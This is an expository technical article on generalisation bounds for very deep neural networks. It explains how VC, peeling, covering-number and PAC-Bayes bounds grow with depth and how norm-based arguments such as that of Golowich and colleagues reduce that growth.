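# Why the generalisation gap of very deep networks is hard to control as depth grows to infinity

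## The generalisation gap and what it means for depth to grow without limit

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. Each of its layers multiplies the previous layer's list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The number of layers, L, is the network's depth. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on n examples with known answers. The generalisation gap is how much worse the network then does, on average, on new examples from the same source than on those n examples.

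*On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (Huang, Sun and Wu, 2026) calls increasing depth a key driver of the success of deep learning. Theorists would like a bound on the generalisation gap that holds however many layers a network has, but most classical bounds get worse as the depth L grows.

### The gap and how to estimate it

Suppose that examples, each an input x with its correct answer y, come independently from one probability distribution. A loss function scores a prediction against the correct answer. In classification the simplest choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, which makes the average loss an error rate. Three quantities then describe a network that computes the function f:

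- the expected loss R(f), which is the average loss over the whole distribution
- the training loss R̂(f), also called the empirical loss, which is the average loss over the n training examples
- the generalisation gap, R(f) − R̂(f).

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) uses "generalization error" to mean the expected error rate, while other authors use it to mean the generalisation gap.

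Nobody can compute R(f) directly because the data distribution is unknown, but the error on a test set not used in training gives an estimate. Suppose a classifier trained on 50,000 photographs mislabels 500 of them, a training error of 1%. If it mislabels 800 of 10,000 new photographs, its test error is 8% and the estimated gap is 7 percentage points. Only the test figure has sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, bounds that error to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence.

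A network can have a small generalisation gap and still perform badly. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always answers "cat" is wrong on about 90% of both the training photographs and new ones, so its gap is close to zero. A bound on the gap gives a bound on the expected loss only when the training loss is added to it. Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that the gap equals the expected error when the training error is zero, which is common for large networks.

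In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after giving every training photograph a random label. *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan's 2021 thesis, reports that the training error still fell to zero, while the network did no better than random guessing on the test set. With ten classes, that is a gap of about 90 percentage points. The same network, trained by the same procedure on the true labels, generalises well. No useful bound on the gap can therefore depend only on the architecture and the number of training examples, n, because it would have to cover the run with random labels too.

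### From one fixed function to a whole class

For a function that someone fixes before drawing the data, a guarantee is easy. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

At n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0055, or about half a percentage point. It does not depend on the depth L, so a network with a million layers gets the same guarantee as a network with one, provided that we fix all its weights before seeing any examples.

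Training violates that condition because it uses the examples to choose the weights. Nagarajan explains that every function has some bad samples, on which its average loss is misleadingly low. For each function, Hoeffding's inequality limits the total probability of these samples to at most δ, but the bad samples differ from one function to the next. An algorithm that sees the sample before choosing a function could therefore always return one for which that sample is bad.

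A lookup-table algorithm stores the training inputs with their correct labels and gives a wrong answer for every other input. Its training error is 0, and its expected error is 100% if inputs practically never repeat. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each table taken separately, since a table built from one sample and tested on a fresh one is wrong everywhere, which matches its expected error. But training error is always measured on the sample used to build the table, so the inequality does not bound the gap between training error and expected error.

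Uniform convergence is the standard way to bound the gap for a trained network. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the gap is below some ε for every function in the hypothesis class at once. This class is the set of all functions that the network can compute under stated limits on its weights. Training returns a function in this class, so the guarantee covers that function regardless of how training selects it.

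For a finite class of N functions, the bound increases only modestly. The probability that at least one function fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, so allowing each function a failure probability of δ/N keeps the total within δ. The bound becomes √( ln(N/δ) / 2n ). With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 1.3 percentage points for a million functions, compared with half a point for one. But a network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, so counting them no longer works and theorists need another measure of how rich the class is.

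A uniform bound also has a drawback unrelated to counting, which is that it has to cover the worst model in the class. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) warns that a single "bad model", with low training error on the sample but large true error, makes the bound too pessimistic, even if training would never return that model. Similarly, Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a uniform convergence bound may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

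### Rademacher complexity

The usual measure of richness comes from a thought experiment described by Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) in *Mathematics of Data Science*. We split the sample at random into two halves and subtract the average loss on one half from the average loss on the other. This difference imitates the gap between training and test loss. Each example's loss gets a plus or minus sign in the calculation, depending on its half. We then ask how large the difference can get if we choose the function after seeing the split.

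Written out for a class F of functions and a sample z₁, …, zₙ, the Rademacher complexity is

Rad(F) = average over random signs of the largest value, over f in F, of (1/n)·[σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₙf(zₙ)],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This is the empirical version, for one given sample. Averaging it over samples gives the population version. In words, it measures how well the best function in the class can correlate with pure noise.

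A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. A class with only the constant functions +1 and −1 has complexity of about 0.08 at n = 100, and this shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1, however large n is.

The standard bound then reads as follows. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

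R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ 2·Rad + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where Rad is the population complexity of the losses that the class produces. The last term is the same as for a single fixed function. The whole cost of letting the data choose the function sits in the term 2·Rad.

Bandeira and colleagues give a short proof, which starts from the largest gap over the class. Replacing one training example changes this gap by at most 1/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality, which is related to Hoeffding's, it seldom exceeds its average by more than the last term of the bound. To bound the average, the proof replaces the unknown expected loss with the average loss on an imaginary second sample of n examples, called a ghost sample. The gap is now a difference between two samples from the same distribution. Swapping an example with its ghost partner doesn't change the joint distribution, so we can attach a random sign to each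 of the n differences. Separating the two samples then gives one copy of the complexity for each, which produces the factor 2.

The loss function's Lipschitz constant connects the bound, which applies to losses, to limits on the weights, which constrain the network's outputs. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, so the function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3. Passing the outputs of a class of functions through a function with Lipschitz constant K multiplies the class's Rademacher complexity by at most K (Talagrand's contraction lemma). The 0-or-1 loss has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps, so proofs usually replace it with a loss that slopes from 1 down to 0.

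For linear predictors whose weight vector has length at most B and whose inputs have length at most r, Bandeira and colleagues show that the complexity is at most Br/√n. This bound does not depend on the number of weights, which could be infinite. Theorists would like a similar bound for deep networks that does not depend on the number of layers.

*A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) records the standard result that Rademacher complexity tightly controls the largest gap in a class, bounding it from below as well as above. The lower bound comes from running the sign argument in reverse. If the complexity of a class grows with depth L, a better proof of uniform convergence for that class will therefore not remove the growth. Avoiding it requires a smaller class or an argument that does not rely on uniform convergence.

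Suppose a class of networks is so rich that it can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample. For any draw of signs, some network then errs exactly where the sign is plus. Half the signs are plus on average, so the complexity of the losses is 1/2, and twice that is 1, already the highest possible error rate. A bound larger than the greatest value the loss can take is called vacuous, and it gives no information. Nagarajan makes this kind of argument about all networks with far more weights than training examples, when the class has no further limits. Valle-Pérez and Louis also ask that a bound come as close as possible to the true error. A bound of 90 points on the 7-point gap in the example above is not vacuous, but it would fail that test.

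### Layers and the size of their weights

Limits on the class usually take the form of limits on the weights, and their effect depends on how the layers fit together. In a plain network each layer replaces its input by a new vector:

new h = σ(W·h + b).

Here h is the output of the previous layer, W is the layer's weight matrix, b is a vector of constants called biases, and σ acts on each coordinate. The most common σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. It has Lipschitz constant 1. Theorists often drop the biases to keep the algebra simple.

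In a residual network each layer adds a correction to its input. Huang and colleagues write the layer as

new h = h + (T/L)·[ W·σ(V·h + b) + c ],

with two weight matrices V and W and two bias vectors b and c. The factor T/L is the step size. T is a constant that does not change with depth, and with T = 1 the step size is simply 1/L. As the network gets deeper, each correction counts for less.

Three measures of the size of a weight matrix recur in the literature, and they give different values for the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5).

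| Norm | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | The largest factor by which the matrix stretches the length of a vector | √45 ≈ 6.71 |
| Frobenius | The square root of the sum of the squared entries | √50 ≈ 7.07 |
| Largest row sum | The largest total of absolute values in any one row | 9 |

The vector (1, 1) illustrates the spectral norm. The matrix sends it to (3, 9), which increases its length from about 1.41 to about 9.49, a ratio of 6.71. The spectral norm is the largest such ratio over all nonzero vectors, so it is the Lipschitz constant of the layer's linear part. If one measures a vector by its largest coordinate instead of its length, the Lipschitz constant is the largest row sum.

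The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, and in wide layers it can be much larger. For example, the matrix of a layer that passes on 100 numbers unchanged has spectral norm 1 and largest row sum 1, but Frobenius norm 10. A bound that multiplies the norms of L such layers together is therefore 10^L times as large with the Frobenius norm as with either of the other two.

### What "infinitely deep" can mean

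"Depth grows to infinity" refers to a sequence of finite-depth networks with L = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where L is the number of layers. Theorems about this sequence differ in what they hold constant as L increases.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, study plain networks of any depth L with a cap on a chosen norm of each weight matrix. The networks need not converge to anything as L grows. Whether the complexity of the class stays below one bound for every L depends strongly on the caps. For example, a plain ReLU network with one number per layer, positive weights and no biases multiplies a positive input by each of its weights in turn. With 100 layers, a cap of 1.1 on each weight lets the network multiply the input by up to about 13,800, while a cap of 0.9 limits the factor to about 0.00003.

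A step size of 1/L can keep the output of a residual network from growing without limit as its depth L increases. If each layer adds 1.1/L times its input, a network of one hundred layers multiplies the input by 2.99, and the factor approaches e^1.1, or about 3.00, as L goes to infinity. With a step size of 1, the same hundred layers would multiply the input by roughly 10³². Under the 1/L scaling, a deep residual network approaches the solution of a differential equation, which gives "infinite depth" a definite meaning.

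One can also repeat a single layer with the same weights, so that the number of weights stays constant as L grows. For residual networks, this is the special case of Huang and colleagues' setting in which the weights of the limiting equation do not change over time. If a plain layer has a Lipschitz constant below 1, however, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that repeating it drives every input towards the same output. The limit is a constant function, and its gap is small because it ignores its input, like the classifier that always answers "cat". Feeding the original input back in at every repetition avoids this collapse.

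Some theorists let the width of the layers, meaning the number of coordinates in h, go to infinity while L stays finite, and only then increase L. The order matters because a quantity of size L divided by the width vanishes if the width goes to infinity first, but grows without limit if the depth does. Analyses of very wide networks also tend to describe training in which the layers' features change slowly. Zhao cautions that a theorem from that regime may not explain how networks learn features at all. Results that take width to infinity first therefore do not automatically apply to a very deep network of ordinary width.

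### One bound for every depth

In each of these settings, it is easy to confuse two kinds of guarantee. The weaker kind gives a separate bound for each depth L. When the depth is fixed and the weights are capped, the gap is at most ε(L, n), which falls to zero as n grows. The stronger kind is a depth-uniform bound, an upper bound on the gap that has the same value for every L. Huang and colleagues use the term in this sense.

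Suppose, for illustration, that the separate bounds were √(L/n). At n = 50,000, a network of 10 layers would have a gap of at most 1.4 percentage points, but at 50,000 layers the bound would reach 100 points and be worthless. More data would increase the depth at which this happens, but such a depth would exist for any n. A bound such as 3/√n avoids this problem because it does not depend on L.

A depth-uniform bound needs a small correction if the designer picks L after looking at the data. The bound may hold with probability 1 − δ at each depth taken separately, and the failure probabilities at different depths can then add up. One remedy is to allow depth L a failure probability of δ/(L(L+1)), since these sum to δ over all depths. The confidence term then grows slowly, with the logarithm of L. At n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and L = 1,000, the correction raises it from about 0.5 to 1.3 percentage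 points.

A bound can be depth-uniform without being non-vacuous, and the reverse is also possible at a given depth. A bound of 13 on an error rate is vacuous even if it stays the same from 10 layers to 10,000. If a bound is 0.2 at 10 layers and doubles with each added layer, it is informative at 10 layers but vacuous by 13. Theorists want a single bound that holds for every depth L, under limits on the weights that trained networks actually satisfy. The bound should be below the greatest possible loss and preferably near the measured gap.

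## Why standard capacity bounds grow with depth

The standard proofs bound the generalisation gap using the capacity of a class of networks, meaning how many different patterns of output its members can produce on a sample. In each proof, a specific step introduces a factor that grows with the depth L, ranging from L to 2^L depending on the proof. Part of this growth reflects what deep networks can compute, and the rest comes only from the method of proof.

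### Counting parameters

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the oldest of these capacity measures. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if its members can produce every possible labelling of those points with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, straight lines in the plane shatter the three corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most √(VC/n) for every function in the class.

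*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that a ReLU network with P weights and L layers has VC dimension at most C·PL log P, where C is a constant. It also constructs networks whose VC dimension is at least c·PL log(P/L), for a smaller constant c. Capacity can therefore grow roughly in proportion to depth even when the number of weights is fixed.

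The proof of the upper bound fixes some inputs and counts the labellings that the network can produce as its weights vary. On each input, a ReLU unit is either on, passing its value through, or off. The proof divides the weight space into regions in which no unit switches on or off for any of the inputs. Within a region, the output is a polynomial in the weights, and a classical lemma limits how many sign patterns a collection of polynomials can take. The logarithm of that limit is roughly proportional to the number of weights involved. Whether a unit in layer 5 is on depends on all the weights in layers 1 to 5, so a weight in layer 1 is counted once for each of the L layers. If all layers have equally many weights, the average weight is counted (L + 1)/2 times.

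Replacing the ReLU with a step function, which outputs only 0 or 1, removes this effect. Each layer's outputs are then constant within each region, so the later counts don't depend on the earlier weights, and the VC dimension is of order P log P at any depth.

Ordinary networks also gain weights as they get deeper. With H units in every layer, P is about LH² and the VC dimension is of order L²H². *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) gives the resulting bound on the gap as √(L²H²/n), ignoring logarithms. At n = 50,000 and H = 100, the bound first exceeds 1 at three layers.

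### Peeling off one layer at a time

Limiting the size of the weights, rather than their number, can also bound a network's capacity. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) does this with a peeling argument, which bounds the complexity of an L-layer class in terms of that of the class with one layer fewer, and then repeats the step. The resulting theorem covers a family of norms. The Frobenius norm case is as follows.

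Let M₁, …, M_L be upper bounds on the Frobenius norms of the layers' weight matrices, and let r be the largest Euclidean norm of an input. The network has a single output, f(x) = w·ReLU(g(x)), where w is the last layer's weight vector and g(x) is the input to the last ReLU. Let R_L be the Rademacher complexity of the class of networks that satisfy these bounds, defined using the absolute value of the signed sum σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ).

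1. Since w is the same for every example, the signed sum equals w·v, where v = σ₁ReLU(g(x₁)) + … + σₙReLU(g(xₙ)).
2. The best choice of w points in the direction of v, which makes |w·v| equal to M_L times the length of v. The last layer has now become the factor M_L.
3. The vector v has one coordinate for each unit in layer L − 1, and these units share the allowance M_{L−1}. The length of v is greatest when a single unit receives the whole allowance, so v shrinks to one number, |σ₁ReLU(u(x₁)) + … + σₙReLU(u(xₙ))|, where u is a network of L − 1 layers with one output.
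4. Removing the ReLU costs a factor of 2, and what remains is the complexity of the class with L − 1 layers.

Together these steps give R_L ≤ 2·M_L·R_{L−1}. After L − 1 repetitions only a linear predictor is left, whose complexity is at most M₁r/√n, so

R_L ≤ 2^(L−1) · M₁·M₂·…·M_L · r/√n.

Later papers usually round the depth factor up to 2^L. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) states the same result as a capacity proportional to the product, over all layers, of 4 times the layer's squared norm. The square root of this product contains the factor 2^L.

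The factor of 2 comes from the absolute value around the sum. When there is no absolute value, Talagrand's contraction lemma removes a function with Lipschitz constant 1 without increasing the bound. When there is one, the proof has to cover both a large positive sum and a large negative sum, and it adds the two cases together. If the activation function satisfies σ(−z) = −σ(z), flipping the sign of the weights turns one case into the other, so a single case is enough. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro used this to remove the exponential factor for such activations when the sum of absolute weights entering each unit is capped. The ReLU lacks this symmetry because it never outputs a negative number.

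They also showed that the ReLU can raise the complexity from one layer to the next. In their example, two functions have the values (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) on three data points. Half their difference is (0.5, −0.5, 0), which the ReLU turns into (0.5, 0, 0). Adding this function to the mixtures of the first two multiplies the complexity by 13/12. An induction that compares each layer only with the one before it must therefore allow for some growth at every step. The example does not prove that the complexity of the whole network grows exponentially, and Golowich and colleagues later reduced 2^L to √L by rearranging the peeling.

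### Approximating every layer

A different proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite list, so that the counting argument for finite classes applies. Every network in the class must give nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as some network on the list. The length of the shortest such list is called the covering number.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, build the list layer by layer. If the list reproduces the input to layer i with some error, passing through the layer multiplies that error by at most the spectral norm sᵢ, and replacing the layer's matrix with one from a finite list adds a new error εᵢ. The whole-network list contains every combination of the layers' choices, so its size is the product of the layers' list sizes, and the logarithm of its size is the sum of their logarithms.

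If every norm is 1, the layers' errors add up. Allowing each layer an error of εᵢ = ε/L keeps the total within ε. The logarithm of one layer's list size is proportional to 1/εᵢ² = L²/ε², so the sum over L layers is proportional to L³/ε². The bound on the gap contains the square root of this sum, so its depth factor is L^(3/2).

Their theorem also uses the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The theorem bounds the expected error by the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most γ, plus a term of order

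(r/γ√n) · s₁·s₂·…·s_L · [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) ]^(3/2),

ignoring logarithms. Here bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of matrix i. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) it is 3 + 6.40 = 9.40.

Dividing by the margin γ is meaningful only because the bound also includes the weight norms. Doubling every weight matrix of an L-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its margins by 2^L but changes no prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* points out that a bound with the margin alone would therefore be invalid, since rescaling the weights could shrink it.

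The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky depends on depth through a sum of L terms, although they describe it as having no explicit dependence on the number of layers outside logarithms and the indices of the sum and product. As Golowich and colleagues note, bᵢ is never smaller than sᵢ, so each term is at least 1 and the bound is at least the norm product times √(L³/n), up to the other factors. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's general theorem can avoid this floor because it measures bᵢ as the distance from a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as the identity for residual networks. If every layer lies within c/L of the identity, the factor L^(3/2) drops to c√L, which still grows with depth.

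"Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks" (Bartlett et al., 2017) tests its bound on AlexNet, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The product of spectral norms tracked the generalisation gap closely during training but kept rising after the gap levelled off. Dividing by the margins removed that rise. These results support the norm product as a measure of how hard the labels are to fit, but both runs used the same depth L, so they do not test the bound's L^(3/2) factor.

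### Adding noise to the weights

The proof of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro is based on how much random noise the trained weights can tolerate. It uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a random network drawn from a distribution rather than to a single network. Before seeing the data, one chooses a prior distribution over weights. After training, one adds noise to the trained weights, which gives a second distribution. The gap, averaged over the noise, is at most of order √(KL/n), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the second distribution is from the prior.

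If Gaussian noise of standard deviation s is added to every weight, and the prior is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation centred on zero, the KL divergence equals the sum of the squared weights divided by 2s². More noise therefore gives a tighter bound. However, the result carries over to the network without noise only if the noise changes no output by more than γ/4.

Suppose again that every norm is 1. Noise in one layer changes the output by order r·s·√H, up to logarithms, where H is the number of units per layer. The changes from L layers add up to order r·L·s·√H, so s can be at most of order γ/(rL√H). Each of the L Frobenius norms is 1, so the squared weights sum to L. KL is therefore of order L · L²H · r²/γ², and the bound on the gap is of order (r/γ)·√(L³H/n).

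The covering argument gives the same factor of L^(3/2). Both proofs divide an error allowance among L layers, so each layer gets 1/L of it. Each layer's contribution to the complexity term grows as the inverse square of its allowance, which gives a factor of L². Summing over the L layers gives L³, and the bound takes the square root.

The noise argument has the simpler proof, but Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro acknowledge that the final version of the covering bound is strictly better. They also compare their bound with parameter counting in the favourable case where the norm product is no larger than the margin requires. For a network with L layers of H units, their bound is then smaller only if the ratio of each layer's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm is well below √(H/L). With 25 layers of 100 units, √(H/L) is 2, but a layer that only rotates its 100 inputs has a ratio of 10. As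 the network gets deeper, each layer can use fewer directions before parameter counting gives the better guarantee.

### How fast the factors grow

Setting every norm, the margin and the input length to 1 leaves the explicit dependence on depth. Dividing each factor in the table by √n gives the order of the bound.

| Method | Depth factor | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting parameters, H units per layer | H·L | 10H | 100H | 1,000H |
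| Peeling | 2^L | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |
| Covering numbers | L^(3/2) | 32 | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| Noise in the weights (PAC-Bayes) | √H·L^(3/2) | 32√H | 1,000√H | 31,623√H |

With n = 50,000 examples, the peeling bound 2ᴸ/√n exceeds 1, and so becomes vacuous, at eight layers, since 2⁸ = 256 and √n is about 224. The covering bound √(L³/n) is 0.97 at 36 layers and becomes vacuous at 37, where it is 1.01. At 100 layers, L³ is a million, so the covering bound is still informative with a few million examples, but the peeling bound would need more than 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

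These figures make the norm-based bounds look better than they are. A layer can have all its norms equal to 1 only if a single row of its matrix is non-zero, so only one of its units responds to the input. A layer that rotates a vector of 100 numbers has a spectral norm of 1, but its row lengths add up to 100. With such layers and a reference matrix of zero, the covering bound at n = 50,000 exceeds 1 at two layers.

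Much of the growth in the case the table describes is an artefact of the proofs. Golowich and colleagues consider networks with one unit per layer, in which every layer after the first either multiplies its input by a constant or outputs zero. A single ReLU unit can therefore compute anything that such a network can, however deep the network is. If the norm product is at most 1, the complexity is of order r/√n at every depth, so for this class the factors 2^L and L^(3/2) come entirely from the proofs.

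Golowich and colleagues proved that the class of networks whose layers have Frobenius norms at most M₁, …, M_L has complexity at least of order r·M₁·…·M_L/√n. A better analysis of the same class therefore cannot remove the norm product.

### Oscillations from a few units

Wider networks can also compute something that one-unit layers cannot. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave a standard example, often called the tent map:

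τ(x) = ReLU( 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) ).

The tent map rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at x = 1. A ReLU network can compute it with two layers of at most two units each.

Applying τ to its own output doubles the number of peaks. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, τ(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so τ(τ(x)) traces a complete tent. It traces another as x goes from 1/2 to 1, giving peaks at 1/4 and 3/4. A third application gives peaks at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and k applications give 2^(k−1) peaks. Since each application uses two layers, a network of L layers has 2^(L/2−1) peaks, which is 512 at 20 layers and about 560 trillion at 100. No layer has more than two units.

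Shallow networks need many more units to do the same. Adding two piecewise linear functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while composing them can multiply these numbers. A network with ℓ layers of m ReLU units therefore has at most (2m)^ℓ pieces on a line. Telgarsky placed 2^k equally spaced points on the interval and gave them alternating labels. For k = 20, a network with 40 layers of two units each classifies all of the roughly one million points correctly, while any network with two layers of at most 181 units each gets at least a sixth of them wrong. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares this with classical results on Boolean circuits, where shallow circuits need exponentially many gates to compute what deep ones can.

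Capacity depends on how many different labellings a network can produce when its weights vary. The repeated tent map is only one function, so its exponentially many oscillations do not by themselves imply an exponentially large gap. Telgarsky (2016) showed in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* that the number of labellings is modest. For example, a network with 100 layers of two units has about 600 weights, and with the tent map's weights it fits 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, alternating labels. But Telgarsky's theorem implies that if a billion points are labelled at random, then almost certainly every choice of weights gets at least a quarter of them wrong. The number of points needed for this result grows polynomially with depth, in line with the VC bounds.

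Norm-based bounds penalise the same function much more heavily. Each application of τ doubles the steepest slope, so the Lipschitz constant after k applications is exactly 2^k. Telgarsky warned in 2015 that an analysis based on Lipschitz constants can accidentally erase the benefit of depth. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) makes this precise with a norm that measures the size of the weights needed to represent a function. For k applications, this norm is at least (2^k − 1)·2^k at any depth of two or more layers, which is more than a million for k = 10. A strict cap on the norm therefore excludes the function, however many layers the network has.

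### Storing labels in binary digits

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues used a similar operation to prove their lower bound on the VC dimension. Their technique, bit extraction, stores the desired labels in the binary digits of a few weights and uses the network's depth to read them out.

Suppose each input specifies a row and a column of a table of 0s and 1s, and the network has to output the entry at that position. The entries of each row, in order, form the digits of a binary fraction, which is stored as a weight of the network. The first layer selects the weight for the specified row. Each later block of layers reads the leading digit and shifts the others one place to the left. For example, if the weight is 0.101 in binary, which is 5/8, the first block reads 1 because the number is at least 1/2. Doubling the number and subtracting 1 leaves 0.01, from which the next block reads 0, and the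 block after that reads 1. The last layers output the digit for the specified column. Since the table can hold any pattern of labels, the network shatters the set of all positions in the table.

With about k layers, Telgarsky's tent map construction can tell whether a whole number below 2^k is odd or even, which amounts to reading its last binary digit.

For a table with 10,000 rows and 100 columns, the published construction uses 503 layers and 13,202 weights and biases, and it shatters a million points. Reading several digits per block instead of one adds the logarithm in PL log(P/L). Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues also proved that bit extraction cannot do better than this, because a network with P weights and L layers can read only about L log(P/L) digits.

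### No bound for every depth without a restriction

The table network rules out a useful guarantee for unrestricted networks of its depth. If we draw 50,000 training examples at random from the million positions, each with a fixed correct label, they cover at most 5% of the positions. Some choice of weights gives the correct label at those positions and the wrong label everywhere else, so its generalisation gap is at least 95 percentage points. This happens even though the network has fewer than 50,000 weights.

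The same argument works for any n. If the number of weights grows at least in proportion to the depth, the lower bound on the VC dimension grows without limit, so at some depth the networks can shatter 20n points. At that depth, any bound that holds for all weights and all data distributions must be at least 0.95, so without limits on the weights, no such bound below 0.95 can hold at every depth. Replacing 20n with a larger multiple of n brings this value arbitrarily close to 1.

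A better training algorithm does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a separate coin toss sets the correct label of each of the million positions in advance. No algorithm can then do better than chance, on average, at positions it has not seen, so one that always reaches zero training error has an average gap of at least 47.5 points. To guarantee a small gap for all data, an algorithm would have to leave some training samples unfitted.

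Bit extraction depends on extreme weights. In the example, each stored weight has 100 binary digits, while an ordinary 32-bit number holds 24, and the units that read the digits use weights of about 5 × 10³⁰. If every weight is a 32-bit number, P weights can take at most 2^(32P) combinations, so the bound for finite classes applies. For a network that repeats one layer with the same 1,000 weights, that bound is about 47 percentage points at n = 50,000, whatever the depth. The bound is informative here, but it becomes vacuous for networks of ordinary size because they have far more weights.

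Every positive result must therefore restrict the class of networks, restrict the algorithm that selects one, or make assumptions about the data. The restriction must also be strong enough. For example, if every layer's Frobenius norm is capped at 1.1, the complexity still grows exponentially with depth. Nagarajan argues that uniform convergence can fail even on the set of networks that training returns.

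## The case for controlling the gap through the size of the weights

Some theorists hold that depth does not harm generalisation as long as a suitable norm of the weights stays below a fixed limit. Golowich and colleagues support this view with the example of networks with one unit per layer, which compute only a linear predictor followed by a ReLU. If the product of the weights is at most M and every input has norm at most r, the complexity of this class is at most Mr/√n at every depth L.

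"Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks" uses networks of width one as a test case, on which a satisfactory bound should depend on the product M of the layers' norms but not on the depth L. For networks of ordinary width, the paper reduces the factor 2^L from standard peeling to √L. It also proves a bound that does not contain L, though this bound falls more slowly as the number of training examples n grows.

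### Peeling inside a logarithm

Standard peeling doubles the bound at every layer. Golowich and colleagues apply the doubling to an exponential and take the logarithm at the end. Each doubling then adds only log 2, so L layers add L·log 2 instead of multiplying the bound by 2^L.

Let M be the product of the caps M₁, …, M_L on the layers' Frobenius norms. Let S(f) be the signed sum σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ) from the definition of Rademacher complexity.

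1. Take any positive number λ. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the largest S(f) is at most (1/λ) times the logarithm of the average of the largest exp(λ·S(f)).
2. Peel off the layers as before. Each layer contributes its cap and a factor of 2, but the 2 now multiplies the exponential. The result is (1/λ)·log( 2^L · average of exp(λZ) ), where Z is M times the length of the vector σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ.
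3. The logarithm splits into (L·log 2)/λ and a term in Z. The average of Z is at most Mr√n, and flipping one sign changes Z by at most 2Mr, so Z seldom strays far from its average. The term in Z is therefore at most Mr√n + λM²r²n/2.
4. Increasing λ shrinks (L·log 2)/λ but enlarges λM²r²n/2. The best choice of λ makes the total Mr√n·(√(2L·log 2) + 1).

Dividing by n gives

complexity ≤ (√(2L·log 2) + 1) · M₁·M₂·…·M_L · r/√n.

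The depth factor is 4.7 at L = 10, 12.8 at L = 100 and 38.2 at L = 1,000. If r and every norm equal 1 and n = 50,000, the new bound first exceeds 1 at about 35,700 layers, compared with eight for standard peeling and 37 for the covering bound.

The same method works with caps on the largest row sum of each matrix. The depth factor is then 2√(L + 1 + log d), where d is the number of input coordinates. This version covers any activation function that acts on each coordinate separately, has Lipschitz constant 1 and maps 0 to 0.

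Replacing the exponential with a faster-growing function might reduce √L further, but the proof would then need the average of that function of Z, which Golowich and colleagues describe as difficult to control.

In *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, Truong (2022) states a bound for ReLU networks that contains a product of norms but no separate depth factor. The proof removes each ReLU without adding a factor to the bound. This step cannot hold in general, because a single ReLU layer multiplies the complexity by 13/12 in the three-point example of Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro.

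### A layer that passes on a single number

Golowich and colleagues remove L altogether by using the fact that a bounded norm product forces some layer to be very simple. Consider a linear network whose matrices are all diagonal with Frobenius norm at most 1. If each layer divides its norm equally between two coordinates, it multiplies both by about 0.71, and after 100 layers both have shrunk to about 10⁻¹⁵ of their original size. The output can stay away from zero only if almost every layer concentrates nearly all its norm on the same coordinate. Such a matrix is close to rank one. A rank-one matrix takes the dot product of its input with one fixed vector and multiplies another fixed vector by the result, so it passes on only a single number.

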